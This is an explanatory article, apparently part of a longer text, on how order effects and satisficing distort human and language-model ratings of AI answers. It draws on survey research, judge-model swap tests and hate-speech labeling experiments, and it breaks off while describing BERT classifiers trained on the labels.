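# Order effects and satisficing in human and model raters of AI outputs

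## How AI outputs are rated, and what satisficing means

Developers of AI systems learn which outputs are better largely by asking raters to compare them. A rater, who may be a person or a language model, reads a prompt (a user's request) and two answers, then picks the better answer. Developers use these choices to train AI systems and to rank them against each other. Survey researchers have worked with a similar task since at least the 1920s, and they know that people's answers depend on the order of the options and the effort people put in, as well as on their opinions. An order effect is any change in answers caused only by the order of presentation. Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with little effort instead of working out the best one.

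### From one verdict to a trained system

Suppose a user asks why the sea has tides, and a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The developer stores a record with three parts: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Many such records make up a preference dataset. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several interfaces for collecting them. Some offer a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Others use eight points, which rules out a tie. Developers usually reduce each rating to a preferred and a rejected answer before training. The three-part record doesn't include where each answer appeared on the screen, so a researcher can look for an order effect only if the developer stored that information separately.

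A single rating task can also produce many comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking was converted into 6 to 36 pairs. If a rater favored whichever answer appeared at the top of the screen, that habit would affect many of those pairs.

The usual next step is a reward model, which learns to predict the verdicts. Developers commonly build one by adding a small final layer to a language model, so that it turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to verdicts. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

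P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead (such as a = 2 and b = 1) gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the records by reducing a quantity called the loss. For each record, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the actual verdict. In the example with scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising verdict changes the scores much more than an expected one.

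In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the system under training then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater has to look at these answers. The training therefore reflects whatever the reward model learned from the raters' verdicts, including any rater habit that happened to correlate with some feature of the text. Developers who only want a ranking can use the same formula with one score per system instead of one per answer.

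*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls the Bradley-Terry model "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". The model's basic form does not account for the order in which items are presented, but *DIAL* (2026) notes that statisticians have known how to add an order term since the 1970s.

A language model that serves as a rater, called a judge model, can make the comparison instead of a person. The developer gives it the prompt, the two answers and written instructions, and it returns a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or a tie. An influential judge prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, includes an instruction to avoid position biases. Developers use judge models to fill preference datasets, replace reward models and evaluate finished systems. Low cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a human comparison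 costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. Order effects fit the human half of that rule badly, because in surveys they often push people's answers in a consistent direction too.

### Satisficing

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, point out that a labeling task for human raters looks much like a web survey, with a question on a screen and a fixed set of answers. But a survey asks many different questions, mostly about the respondent, and then ends. A labeling job repeats much the same question about one item after another, and labelers often continue until they choose to stop. If anything, this repetition makes the survey findings about effort more relevant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists fatigue and interface design among the factors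 that change raters' judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares developers' widely differing ways of choosing raters, wording instructions, checking validity and combining conflicting verdicts, and finds that technical reports often don't explain these choices.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed the theory of satisficing in surveys in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), borrowing the word from Herbert Simon. His later review, Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, starts from what a careful respondent does. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, had already described answering an attitude question as a process in four stages. Applied to a rater with two AI answers, the steps look like this:

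1. Interpret the question. The rater has to decide what "better" means for this prompt.
2. Retrieve the relevant information. A survey respondent searches memory; a rater also has to read both answers.
3. Integrate the information into one judgment, for example by weighing a factual slip in one answer against a muddled explanation in the other.
4. Report the judgment by choosing one of the options on offer.

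In Krosnick's terms, a respondent who carries out all four steps thoroughly and without bias is optimizing. In weak satisficing, the respondent still takes every step, but carelessly. A weakly satisficing rater might read answer A closely, find it good enough and skim answer B. In strong satisficing, the respondent reads the question superficially, skips retrieval and integration, and picks an answer that looks defensible or picks one at random. Krosnick treats optimizing and strong satisficing as the two ends of a continuum, with many degrees of carelessness in between.

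Satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and as the respondent's ability and motivation fall. Unclear wording, information that is hard to recall, a fast pace and distractions all make a task harder. Ability includes practice at thinking about the topic and having already formed a judgment about it. Motivation depends on whether the topic matters to the respondent, whether the answers seem likely to have useful consequences, and how tired the respondent is. All three conditions are present when a rater late in a long session compares two long, nearly equal answers on an unfamiliar subject.

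According to the theory, order effects arise because people tend to look for reasons in favor of each option they consider, and most options on a questionnaire are reasonable enough to have one or two. When the options are written, a weak satisficer therefore tends to settle on an early one, a pattern called primacy. When an interviewer reads them aloud, the listener has little time to think about any but the last, which is also the freshest in memory, so the theory mostly predicts recency, the favoring of late options. Survey experiments broadly support both predictions. AI answers usually appear as text on a screen, which would suggest primacy in human raters, though Krosnick had lists of short options in mind rather than two essays side by side.

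Satisficing has other signs. One is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement whatever its content. Across ten studies in Krosnick's review, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Another is nondifferentiation, where a respondent gives every item in a set the same rating, such as calling equality, freedom and happiness all "very important". A rater who gives every AI answer four out of five would produce the same pattern, and those scores would not show which answer is better.

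"Don't know" answers are harder to interpret, because some people choose that option to avoid thinking, while others have no view, feel torn or did not understand the question. Removing the option can produce non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no opinion on the question. People will offer opinions even on topics that researchers have made up. But offering the option does not make the data more reliable, according to the studies Krosnick reviews, and people who first decline to give an opinion often express valid ones when an interviewer presses them. Designers of rating interfaces face a related choice when they decide whether to let raters declare a tie.

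None of these signs proves satisficing by itself. Agreeable people may acquiesce out of temperament, and some respondents may defer to an interviewer of higher status. Order can also affect respondents who are trying hard. Krosnick describes experiments in which people gave more weight to information that came later in a question because they assumed the researcher had put the background first and the important part last. An option can also look better because it follows an implausible one. It therefore helps to use "order effect" for the pattern in the answers and "satisficing" for one explanation of it. The distinction matters even more for judge models, because it isn't obvious what tiredness or motivation would mean for them.

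### Position, sequence and noise

A position effect is an order effect among the options of a single question, such as when a rater favors the left-hand answer regardless of its content. A sequence effect occurs when earlier items change how a rater judges later ones. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a very hateful social media post that makes the posts after it seem milder. Fatigue and growing experience can also produce sequence effects. A judge model that grades a whole batch in a single prompt can show a sequence effect, but one that receives each pair in a separate request can't, because its prompt contains no earlier items.

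Swapping the left and right answers does not correct for the effect of the previous item, which needs a different remedy. According to *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’*, an explainer from the US polling organization Pew Research Center, researchers who find a sequence effect among survey questions typically report only the answers of people who received the question first.

Position effects also need to be distinguished from random noise. A noisy rater gives different verdicts on the same pair without favoring either position, and the errors tend to cancel over many comparisons. A systematic bias remains unless the study is designed to cancel it. For example, raters might choose the first answer 60% of the time when two systems' answers are equally good. If one system always comes first, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of 0.41 points, the natural logarithm of 60/40, and more comparisons would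 only make that false lead look more certain. If each system comes first half the time, the lead disappears.

Judge models show both kinds of error, bias and noise. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three of them compare summaries in both orders and sorted the unstable results by which position, if any, the judge favored. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 unstable comparisons. It chose the last-shown summary both times in 794 of these and the first-shown both times in one, while 113 followed no fixed pattern, so its instability was mostly bias. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 unstable comparisons, of which 68 favored the last position, 38 the first and 36 neither. This looks much more like noise with a mild lean toward the last position. A developer who counted only unstable comparisons would learn that Claude Haiku 4.5 was less stable, but not that the two judges had different problems.

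### Split ballots and swap tests

Survey researchers usually detect order effects with a split-ballot experiment, in which random parts of the sample get different versions of a question. Fowler (2004) used split ballots to compare original questions with improved versions. To test order instead of wording, researchers show half the respondents option A first and the other half option B first. Because respondents are assigned at random, a difference between the halves that is too large to be sampling error must come from the order.

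Diaz, Grady and Kuklinski explain in *Survey Experiments and the Quest for Valid Interpretation* that random assignment identifies an average effect. An average can reveal little about individuals. Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether plenty of "jobs" were available nearby and the other half about "good jobs", and 60% and 48%, respectively, said yes. The average effect is 12 percentage points. But each person answered only one version, so the share whose answer depended on the wording could be anywhere from 12%, if everyone affected moved in the same direction, to 92%, if people moved in both directions and mostly canceled out. Order experiments have the same limitation. If half the raters favor the first answer and the other half favor the second equally strongly, a split ballot finds no effect, even though order sways every rater.

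A swap test avoids this by showing the same pair to the same rater in both orders and comparing the verdicts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, describes the test as an invariance check within a single judge. A stable judge that chose A should choose B after the swap, because its preferred answer has moved, and a tie should stay a tie. The test is harder to use with people, who may remember the first showing and repeat their verdict to be consistent. A judge model in a fresh session has no memory of the first showing, which is why research on judge models often uses swap tests and research on people often uses split ballots.

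The main result of a swap test is position consistency, the share of pairs on which the rater picks the same answer in both orders. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) also reports the share of inconsistent pairs on which the judge chose the first-shown text. If a judge picks the same answer twice on 70 of 100 pairs, the first position twice on 20 and the second position twice on 10, its position consistency is 70%, and it chose the first position on two thirds of the inconsistent pairs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts the pairs on which a judge picks the same position twice. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts every verdict that fails to reverse properly, including a tie in one order and a preference in the other, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable.

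Low consistency does not by itself show a position effect. If each pair is shown in both orders and ties are not allowed, a judge choosing at random would pick the same position twice on half of all pairs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, four judge models picked the same position twice on 24% to 53% of pairs when they had to choose, so the least stable one did no better than chance on this measure. To distinguish random choice from position bias, a researcher can check whether the inconsistent verdicts favor one position, and can also repeat the same pair in the same order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separately measures instability across these identical trials, where any change has to be noise.

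*Pair Difficulty Matters* found position bias mostly where the two texts were close in quality. Satisficing theory predicts this, because close pairs are harder to judge. But a small, constant preference for one position would produce the same pattern with no change in effort, since it would change the result only when the texts were nearly tied.

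## Two survey studies of the order of answer options

Satisficing theory predicts larger order effects among people who find a question hard. A fixed preference for one position would not obviously vary with education or vocabulary, so researchers can test the two explanations by checking whose answers change with the order of the options. *An evaluation of a cognitive theory of response-order effects in survey measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) did this with a list that people read from a card, and found primacy effects. Twenty years later, a team that included Krosnick pooled 548 experiments in which people heard two options over the telephone, and found mostly recency effects.

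### Thirteen qualities on a card

The General Social Survey is a long-running US survey that the research organization NORC conducts mainly through personal interviews. In 1984 its interviewers showed each respondent a card listing 13 qualities that a child might have. They asked for the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of all, then for the three least important and the least important of all. Two thirds of the respondents saw the standard card, which began with good manners and ended with being a good student. The other third saw the list in reverse. After dropping the 8.3% of respondents who gave incomplete answers, Krosnick and Alwin had 905 people with the standard card and 446 with the reversed one. The table gives the percentage of each group that put each quality among the three most desirable.

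| Quality | Place on standard card | Standard card | Reversed card | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4 | 10.1 | +16.3 |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 19.1 | 14.6 | +4.5 |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7 | 48.4 | +17.3 |
| Is neat and clean | 4 | 6.6 | 7.4 | −0.8 |
| Has sound judgment | 5 | 38.6 | 40.8 | −2.2 |
| Has self-control | 6 | 11.5 | 13.7 | −2.2 |
| Acts like a boy or like a girl | 7 | 3.1 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
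| Gets along with other children | 8 | 14.4 | 10.8 | +3.6 |
| Obeys parents | 9 | 30.7 | 36.8 | −6.1 |
| Is responsible | 10 | 34.1 | 33.4 | +0.7 |
| Is considerate | 11 | 24.9 | 39.5 | −14.6 |
| Is interested in how things work | 12 | 17.9 | 24.9 | −7.0 |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5 | 16.4 | −9.9 |

The three qualities at each end of the card all did significantly better near the top. Obedience also gained when it moved from ninth place to fifth, but responsibility and neatness did no better in fourth place than in tenth. The advantage therefore seems to be mostly limited to the first three places, rather than declining steadily down the card.

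Honesty ranked first and judgment second with both cards, but the rest of the ranking was less stable. When the order of the options was reversed, good manners fell from fifth to eleventh and being a good student rose from twelfth to seventh.

Order had almost no effect on which qualities people called least important. Only good manners shifted significantly, from 20.7% with the standard card to 25.8% with the reversed one. This shift looks like a side effect of the earlier question, since people who had just called manners desirable were unlikely to call them unimportant. Among people who had not called manners desirable, the shares come to 28% and 29%. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that order had little effect here because people already knew the list and had three fewer qualities to consider. It is also unlikely that many people were simply pointing at the top of the card, because that habit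 would have affected both questions.

### Education, vocabulary and correlations

Krosnick and Alwin tested the satisficing explanation by comparing people at two levels of what they called cognitive sophistication. The lower group had no more than a high school education and got at most six words right on a ten-word vocabulary test. The higher group had at least some college education and got seven or more right. All six qualities at the ends of the card shifted significantly in the lower group, but only one of them did in the higher group.

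That contrast somewhat overstates the difference. The two groups differed in size, which affects which shifts reach significance, and the shift was larger among the less educated for only four of the six qualities. A direct test found a significant difference between the groups for being considerate, being a good student and obeying parents, and a borderline one for trying to succeed. Education is also correlated with many other things. Less educated respondents might have had less settled views about these qualities, for example, and not just less patience with a long list. But the analysis dropped respondents who gave incomplete answers, and they had less education and smaller vocabularies than the rest, so it may have excluded some of the people most likely to satisfice.

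To check whether order affected more than the percentages, Krosnick and Alwin scored each quality from 1 (least valued of all) to 5 (most valued of all). Both the spread of the scores and the way they varied together differed significantly between the two cards. In the 1950s many survey researchers had believed that changing a question's form could raise or lower the share choosing an answer without changing its correlations with other answers. If they had been right, an analyst who cared only about relationships could have ignored order.

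Earlier research had found that people's choices fall along a single dimension, with obedience and good manners at one end and judgment and curiosity at the other. Krosnick and Alwin used factor analysis, a method that estimates how strongly each answer reflects a hidden dimension, and found the same dimension whichever card people saw. But a quality tended to have more variation that the dimension did not explain when it was near the top of the card. They interpret this as a sign that less educated people favored the top qualities because of their position, while other people did not, which added variation unrelated to values.

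The order of the card may also have changed how strongly values appeared to depend on income. People with higher incomes leaned toward judgment and curiosity, and the size of this correlation was 0.27 with the standard card and 0.46 with the reversed one. The difference narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level, and Krosnick and Alwin could not explain it. Still, it illustrates a risk in training a reward model on people's choices. Presentation order can change which characteristics seem to go with a preference, as well as how often each option wins.

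### A fault in the random assignment

In a footnote, Krosnick and Alwin report that the assignment of cards "was not purely random". People who received the standard card were better educated than those who received the reversed one. From how education was related to the answers, they concluded that this imbalance probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

*Problems in Form Randomization on the General Social Surveys* (Smith and Peterson, 1986) describes a fault in the survey's experiments from 1978 to 1985. NORC rotated the versions of the questionnaire down its list of households (X, Y, Z, then X again). It also listed the adults in each household from oldest to youngest and used a second rotation to choose which one to interview. The two rotations were synchronized, so in 1984, when there were three versions, version X in three-adult households always went to the oldest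 adult, version Y to the second oldest and version Z to the youngest.

About 10% of the 1984 interviews had this problem, too few to explain the main result. Even if all of those people chose honesty when given the standard card and none did when given the reversed one, the gap would be only 10 points, compared with the 17.3 observed. The real distortion was probably much smaller. When Smith and Peterson reweighted the survey's experiments to correct the fault, the effects that were significant both before and after changed by an average of 1.4 points. They also found that the fault mostly linked the versions to age and sex, and had little to do with education. The educational imbalance in the card experiment may therefore be partly due to chance.

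NORC later made the same kind of mistake in its surveys of 2002, 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. Christian, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Assignment Error by Ballot and Form*, found the error after outside researchers noticed that the versions had different proportions of men and women. In 2018, women made up 61.3% of the people who received version X, and reweighting reduced this to 53.8%. The effect on most results was again small. For questions that appeared on only some versions, correcting the error moved the estimates by an average of 0.42 points.

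A tool for rating AI answers could easily have a similar fault. For example, it might put one system's answer on the left in every odd-numbered task, while a separate rule sends the odd-numbered tasks to one team of raters. No analysis of the verdicts could then separate the effect of position from a difference between the teams. Choosing the order at random for each task avoids this problem, because the order then doesn't depend on the team or anything else about the task.

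### Why reading favors early options and listening favors late ones

People tend to look for reasons in favor of an option, which helps whichever option they think about most. Krosnick and Alwin argue that when options are shown on a card, the first few also set a standard for judging the others, and thoughts about the earlier options interfere with considering the last ones. Settling for early options should be most common when a list is long and many of its options seem about equally good. The list of 13 desirable qualities in a child fits this description fairly well.

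In a telephone interview, respondents think most about the last option because interviewers usually pause longest after reading it. The effect of order is harder to predict in long spoken lists. Listeners tend to retain the first few items in long-term memory and the last few in short-term memory, so options at both ends may have an advantage. With only two options, there is much less to forget, so the natural prediction is a recency effect, in which respondents favor the last option.

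The evidence was less consistent than this account suggests. Five years after the card study, *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann, 1992) still described the conditions for primacy and recency as poorly specified and many findings as apparently inconsistent.

Later eye-tracking research gives some support to the explanation for written lists. In *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, a test of an on-screen decision aid for patients, people spent 23% of their viewing time on the first item in a list and 13% on the last. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2010), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, found that survey respondents were reluctant to read definitions that were only a click away or to look at initially hidden options. Some people took far more of these shortcuts than others.

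Neither study used a layout much like two AI answers next to each other. Selivanova and Krabbe (2018), in *Eye tracking to explore attendance in health-state descriptions*, came closer by showing people pairs of health descriptions side by side. Participants looked at the left description slightly longer. The study had only ten participants, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the strong primacy in a list of 13 options may not carry over to a pair.

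The options in both of the main studies had no natural order. Reversing a rating scale, such as one that runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", seems to matter less than reordering such options. *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* reviews ten studies of such reversals, and in all but one the average answer changed by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. This suggests that designers of rating screens have more reason to worry about the order of the AI answers than about the direction of the scale.

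### The telephone experiments

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) tested the predictions for spoken options. The team used 548 split-ballot experiments, each on a question with two options, from 149 US telephone surveys, mostly about politics, that Gallup conducted between 1995 and 2000. For each experiment, they subtracted the percentage of respondents who chose an option when they heard it first from the percentage who chose it when they heard it last. A positive result means recency, and a negative one means primacy.

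The experiments showed an average recency effect of 2.19 points. Recency was significant in 19.2% of them, while primacy was significant in 1.8%, no more than expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

The remaining 79% of experiments had no significant effect, but order may still have affected answers in some of them. The average experiment had 853 respondents, or about 427 for each order. If a question divides people evenly, two groups of that size must differ by nearly 7 points for the difference to be significant. A researcher would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 2.19 points. A developer who runs one small check on human raters and finds no order effect has therefore learned very little about effects of this size.

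The 2.19-point effect is also far smaller than the biggest shifts in the card experiment. Having two options instead of 13 probably explains some of the gap, since satisficing theory predicts larger effects in long lists. But the two studies also differed in topic and medium, and the telephone figure is an average over hundreds of questions, so they can't show how much each difference contributed.

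Harder questions produced more recency. Holbrook and colleagues measured difficulty with an index from 0 to 1 that combined the number of sentences in the question, words per sentence and letters per word. With other features of the question held constant, an increase of 0.1 in the index was associated with about 1.8 points more recency. Full-sentence options had 1.9 points more recency than single-word options. Recency was also somewhat weaker when the options were simple opposites, such as "friendly" and "not friendly", which require the listener to understand only one idea.

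The recency effect also varied with education, averaging 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among high school graduates and 0.57 among people with some college education. Difficult wording strongly influenced the two less educated groups but had almost no influence on people who had been to college. This fits satisficing theory, which predicts that order matters most when a question is demanding and the respondent finds it hard to process. A fixed preference for the last option would not by itself explain why wording affected some people and not others.

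This support is limited. Gallup did not assign difficult wording at random, so complicated questions may have been about issues on which people had weaker opinions. The question features together explained only 17% of the variation between experiments. The average effect was about the same for people under 65 (2.21 points) and older people (2.07 points), although the team had expected age to matter because working memory declines late in life.

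### Fatigue

The order effect also tended to grow as an interview went on, by about 0.03 points for each earlier question. At that rate, 50 extra questions would add 1.5 points, compared with an average effect of 2.19 points. Some questions in the data came after more than 70 others.

Holbrook and colleagues then looked separately at the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions. Recency did not increase with the number of earlier questions in this range, which agrees with an older study of short Gallup interviews. This result does not establish that fatigue begins after about 20 questions. The estimated change was −0.08 points per question with a standard error of 0.06, which is statistically compatible with the overall figure of 0.03. At 0.03 points per question, 20 questions would add only 0.6 points, which would be difficult to detect. Early questions could still have had order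 effects, because the analysis tested only whether recency grew with the number of earlier questions.

Late questions may also have differed from early ones in ways the analysis did not capture. Experiments that put the same questions at different points in a questionnaire avoid this problem. Neuert (2024), in *The Effect of Question Positioning on Data Quality in Web Surveys*, ran two such experiments, one with eye tracking, and found that answers were poorer when a question came at the end of a web survey than at the beginning.

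*Data Quality in Telephone Surveys and the Effect of Questionnaire Length* (Roberts, Eva and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger experiment in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland. The researchers randomly assigned people to telephone interviews of about 30, 45 or 60 minutes and placed the same questions on well-being after 36, 86 or 141 other items. They looked for signs of satisficing, including "don't know" answers, identical ratings and a preference for the first or last point on a scale. Their main conclusion was that answer quality was lower when the questions came later.

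But random assignment did not make the groups fully comparable. The people who answered after 36 items had agreed to a second 30-minute appointment, and 35% of them were retired, compared with 25% of those who answered after 141 items. Roberts and colleagues controlled statistically for such differences, but they could only control for characteristics that the survey measured.

The more recent *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline in an experiment. The researchers sent 4,000 Austrian households a questionnaire to complete online or on paper, with an expected length of either 35 or 50 minutes. In both versions, people skipped about three of the 121 questions the researchers compared, and their ratings on a set of 21 items were equally varied. The shorter version did get a slightly higher response rate (38% against 34%).

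These results conflict less than they appear to. Both Austrian questionnaires were long, so people may have been tired by the end of either one, and they could take breaks at any time. Hanson and colleagues also did not measure the effect of option order. Together, the experiments provide a reasonable case for recording how many comparisons a human rater has already made and for spreading each system's answers evenly over the session. They do not provide a good estimate of how quickly order effects would grow when someone compares AI answers for several hours.

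### Opposite biases that cancel

Opposite order effects can cancel in a split ballot. Holbrook and colleagues had this problem with questions that sound complete before the interviewer has read the options, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" A listener may settle on an answer after the first sentence and then choose the first option that seems to fit. Questions of this type had 1.54 points less recency than questions beginning with phrases like "Which of the following", which encourage people to wait for all the options.

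The team also measured pauses in recordings of 71 interviews. Interviewers paused for an average of 0.38 seconds after the opening sentence of a question of this type, and for 0.32 seconds between the two options of a question with no such opening sentence. The longer pause after the opening sentence fits the explanation, but the difference was only marginally significant and the team compared just one question of each kind.

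Holbrook and colleagues warn that the weaker order effect may not mean this wording produces more careful answers. Some satisficing listeners could have favored the first option while others favored the last, so that the two effects canceled in the average. The data could not distinguish this cancellation from less satisficing.

An average order effect could hide a lot of careless answering. Suppose that 60% of respondents think carefully, and 80% of them prefer option A. Another 20% of respondents always choose the first option, and the remaining 20% always choose the last. Option A then gets 68% of the answers whether it is listed first or last, with 48 points from the careful respondents and 20 from the group that always chooses that position. The measured order effect is zero, although 40% of the respondents never considered the options.

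Researchers can sometimes find shifts in opposite directions by dividing respondents into groups. Smith did this in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* for the order of whole questions (a sequence effect). When interviewers asked about alienation first, people generally expressed less confidence in major companies. But among the least alienated respondents, 51.5% had a great deal of confidence when the alienation questions came first, compared with 40.0% when they came later. This reversal is based on 108 people and could be due to sampling chance. The method also works only if the researcher has measured a characteristic that distinguishes people whose answers shift in different directions.

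### What rotating the options leaves unrepaired

Holbrook and colleagues mainly recommend that survey organizations routinely rotate the order of the options. Gallup already did so, but the vast majority of organizations did not. With two options, this takes only two versions of the question.

Showing a longer list in forward and reversed order does not treat all its items equally. In the card experiment, honesty was third on one card and eleventh on the other, so it was near the top once. Judgment was fifth and ninth, so it was never in the first three places, which seemed to give most of the advantage. To treat all 13 qualities equally, a designer would need at least 13 orders, with each quality appearing once in every position, or a new random order for each person. The same applies when a rater ranks several AI answers at once.

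Even perfect rotation does not recover the answers people would have given if they had thought carefully. In the example above, 80% of the careful respondents preferred option A, but the rotated survey gives it only 68% because careless answers pull the result toward an even split. In a Bradley-Terry model, option A's lead would shrink from 1.39 points to 0.75. The model would still rank option A first, but it would underestimate careful respondents' preference for it by almost half.

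This can also create false differences between groups. Suppose that a second group of respondents has the same preferences, but only 10% answer carelessly. With rotation, option A would get 77% in that group and 68% in the first. An analyst could easily mistake the nine-point gap for a disagreement about the options, when the groups differ only in how carefully they answered.

Krosnick and Alwin had already raised a related objection to randomizing the order for each respondent. Randomizing turns the order effect into random error across the sample, but "individual responses would still be distorted". This may be acceptable for an opinion poll that reports only percentages. It matters more in a preference dataset, where each verdict becomes a separate training example and a careless choice looks the same as a considered one.

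They also considered randomization expensive, which was reasonable when interviewers carried printed cards but hardly applies to software. They proposed shortening the list instead, or warning people that the next question is difficult and needs extra concentration, but had not tested either idea. Holbrook and colleagues also recommend plainer wording and shorter questionnaires. However, Gallup's interviews averaged 18 minutes or less and they still found a good number of order effects, so brevity alone is not enough.

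## Labeling offensive tweets: screen layout and item order

In the two survey studies, the order of the options changed published percentages. When people label data to train an AI system, the design of the labeling form may affect their answers and therefore what the system learns. A group of survey methodologists and machine learning researchers tested this with split-ballot experiments. They paid people to decide whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language and randomly varied how the screen asked for the decision.

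### A second question that labelers could avoid

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*) recruited 1,007 people for the group's first experiment through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person labeled 20 tweets. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*) describe the experiment's three labeling formats. In the simplest, people chose the category that fit best: hate speech, offensive language or neither. In the second, they first said whether the tweet contained hate speech, and were asked about offensive language only if they answered "no". In the third, they first said whether it contained offensive language, and were asked about hate speech only if they answered "yes".

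*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports the resulting label rates. The last column below shows the remainder up to 100%, which should consist almost entirely of tweets that people put in neither category.

| Format | Hate speech (%) | Offensive language (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3 | 40.0 | 18.7 |
| Hate speech first, then offensive language after a "no" | 46.6 | 35.4 | 18.0 |
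| Offensive language first, then hate speech after a "yes" | 39.3 | 33.8 | 26.9 |

In the format that began with offensive language, people saw the hate speech question only if they had said the tweet was offensive. The 33.8% must therefore be tweets they found offensive but not hateful.

The differences fit what survey researchers call motivated misreporting. Eckman and colleagues explain that respondents learn which answers lead to more questions and avoid giving them. When the hate speech question came first, a "yes" ended the questions about that tweet, and people gave the most hate speech labels. When the offensive language question came first, a "no" ended them, and the share of tweets with neither label was about eight percentage points higher than in the other formats. The question order may also have changed how people thought about the tweets, and these rates can't separate the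 two explanations.

Tools for rating AI answers can create the same temptation, for example by asking for a written explanation only when a rater reports a problem. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports a similar result from a later experiment. People checking labels that supposedly came from an AI corrected fewer of them when they also had to supply the right value for each error they flagged.

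Half of the versions in the tweet experiment offered a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% of labelers chose it, and offering it did not change the overall distribution of labels. This is mildly reassuring for designers who worry that raters will use such an option to avoid thinking, although raters may be more tempted to call a tie between two long answers than to say "don't know" about one tweet.

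### Five layouts for the same tweets

The second experiment removed the shortcut. Kern and colleagues took 3,000 tweets from an older collection, deliberately including many that earlier labelers had disagreed on. They recruited 917 people on Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of the task. Everyone first read the same definitions, which said that hate speech expresses hatred toward a group or aims to insult its members, while offensive language is highly offensive to some people but falls short of hate speech. Each person labeled up to 50 tweets, and three people labeled each tweet in each version, which produced 44,900 usable sets of labels.

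| Version | Layout | People | Offensive language (%) | Hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet, with boxes for hate speech, offensive language and neither | 184 | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 183 | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 182 | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 179 | 54.4 | 33.5 |
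| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 189 | 59.0 | 31.8 |

People who saw everything on one screen applied both labels least often. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

Satisficing is one plausible reason. The single screen let people tick both hate speech and offensive language, but Eckman and colleagues note that survey respondents often stop after one or two reasonable choices in a select-all question, whereas separate yes-or-no questions encourage them to consider each option. The hate speech box came first, so a person who stopped early would have been more likely to leave out offensive language. Consistent with this, the single screen lowered offensive language labels by 7.2 points compared with version B, but hate speech labels by only 2.8.

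There are at least two other explanations. Seeing both categories together may lead people to exaggerate the difference between them and treat them as alternatives. Separate yes-or-no questions may also encourage acquiescence, in which case the rates in the other four versions would be too high. Kern and colleagues could not settle this because they had no true labels. They also regretted not testing directly for a position effect by including a version of the single screen with the boxes in the opposite order.

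The order of the two questions made little difference when people answered both about one tweet before moving to the next. Versions B and C differ by 0.3 points for offensive language and 1.4 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as clearly significant, but it deserves some caution because it is only about twice the standard error expected from that many independent labels. Order mattered more when people answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other. They labeled 54.4% of tweets offensive when the offensive-language question came second and 59.0% when it came first.

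### What the classifiers learned

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and tested it on the other 750. Each classifier was based on BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. To reduce the influence of chance, Kern and colleagues repeated each training ten times and averaged the results.

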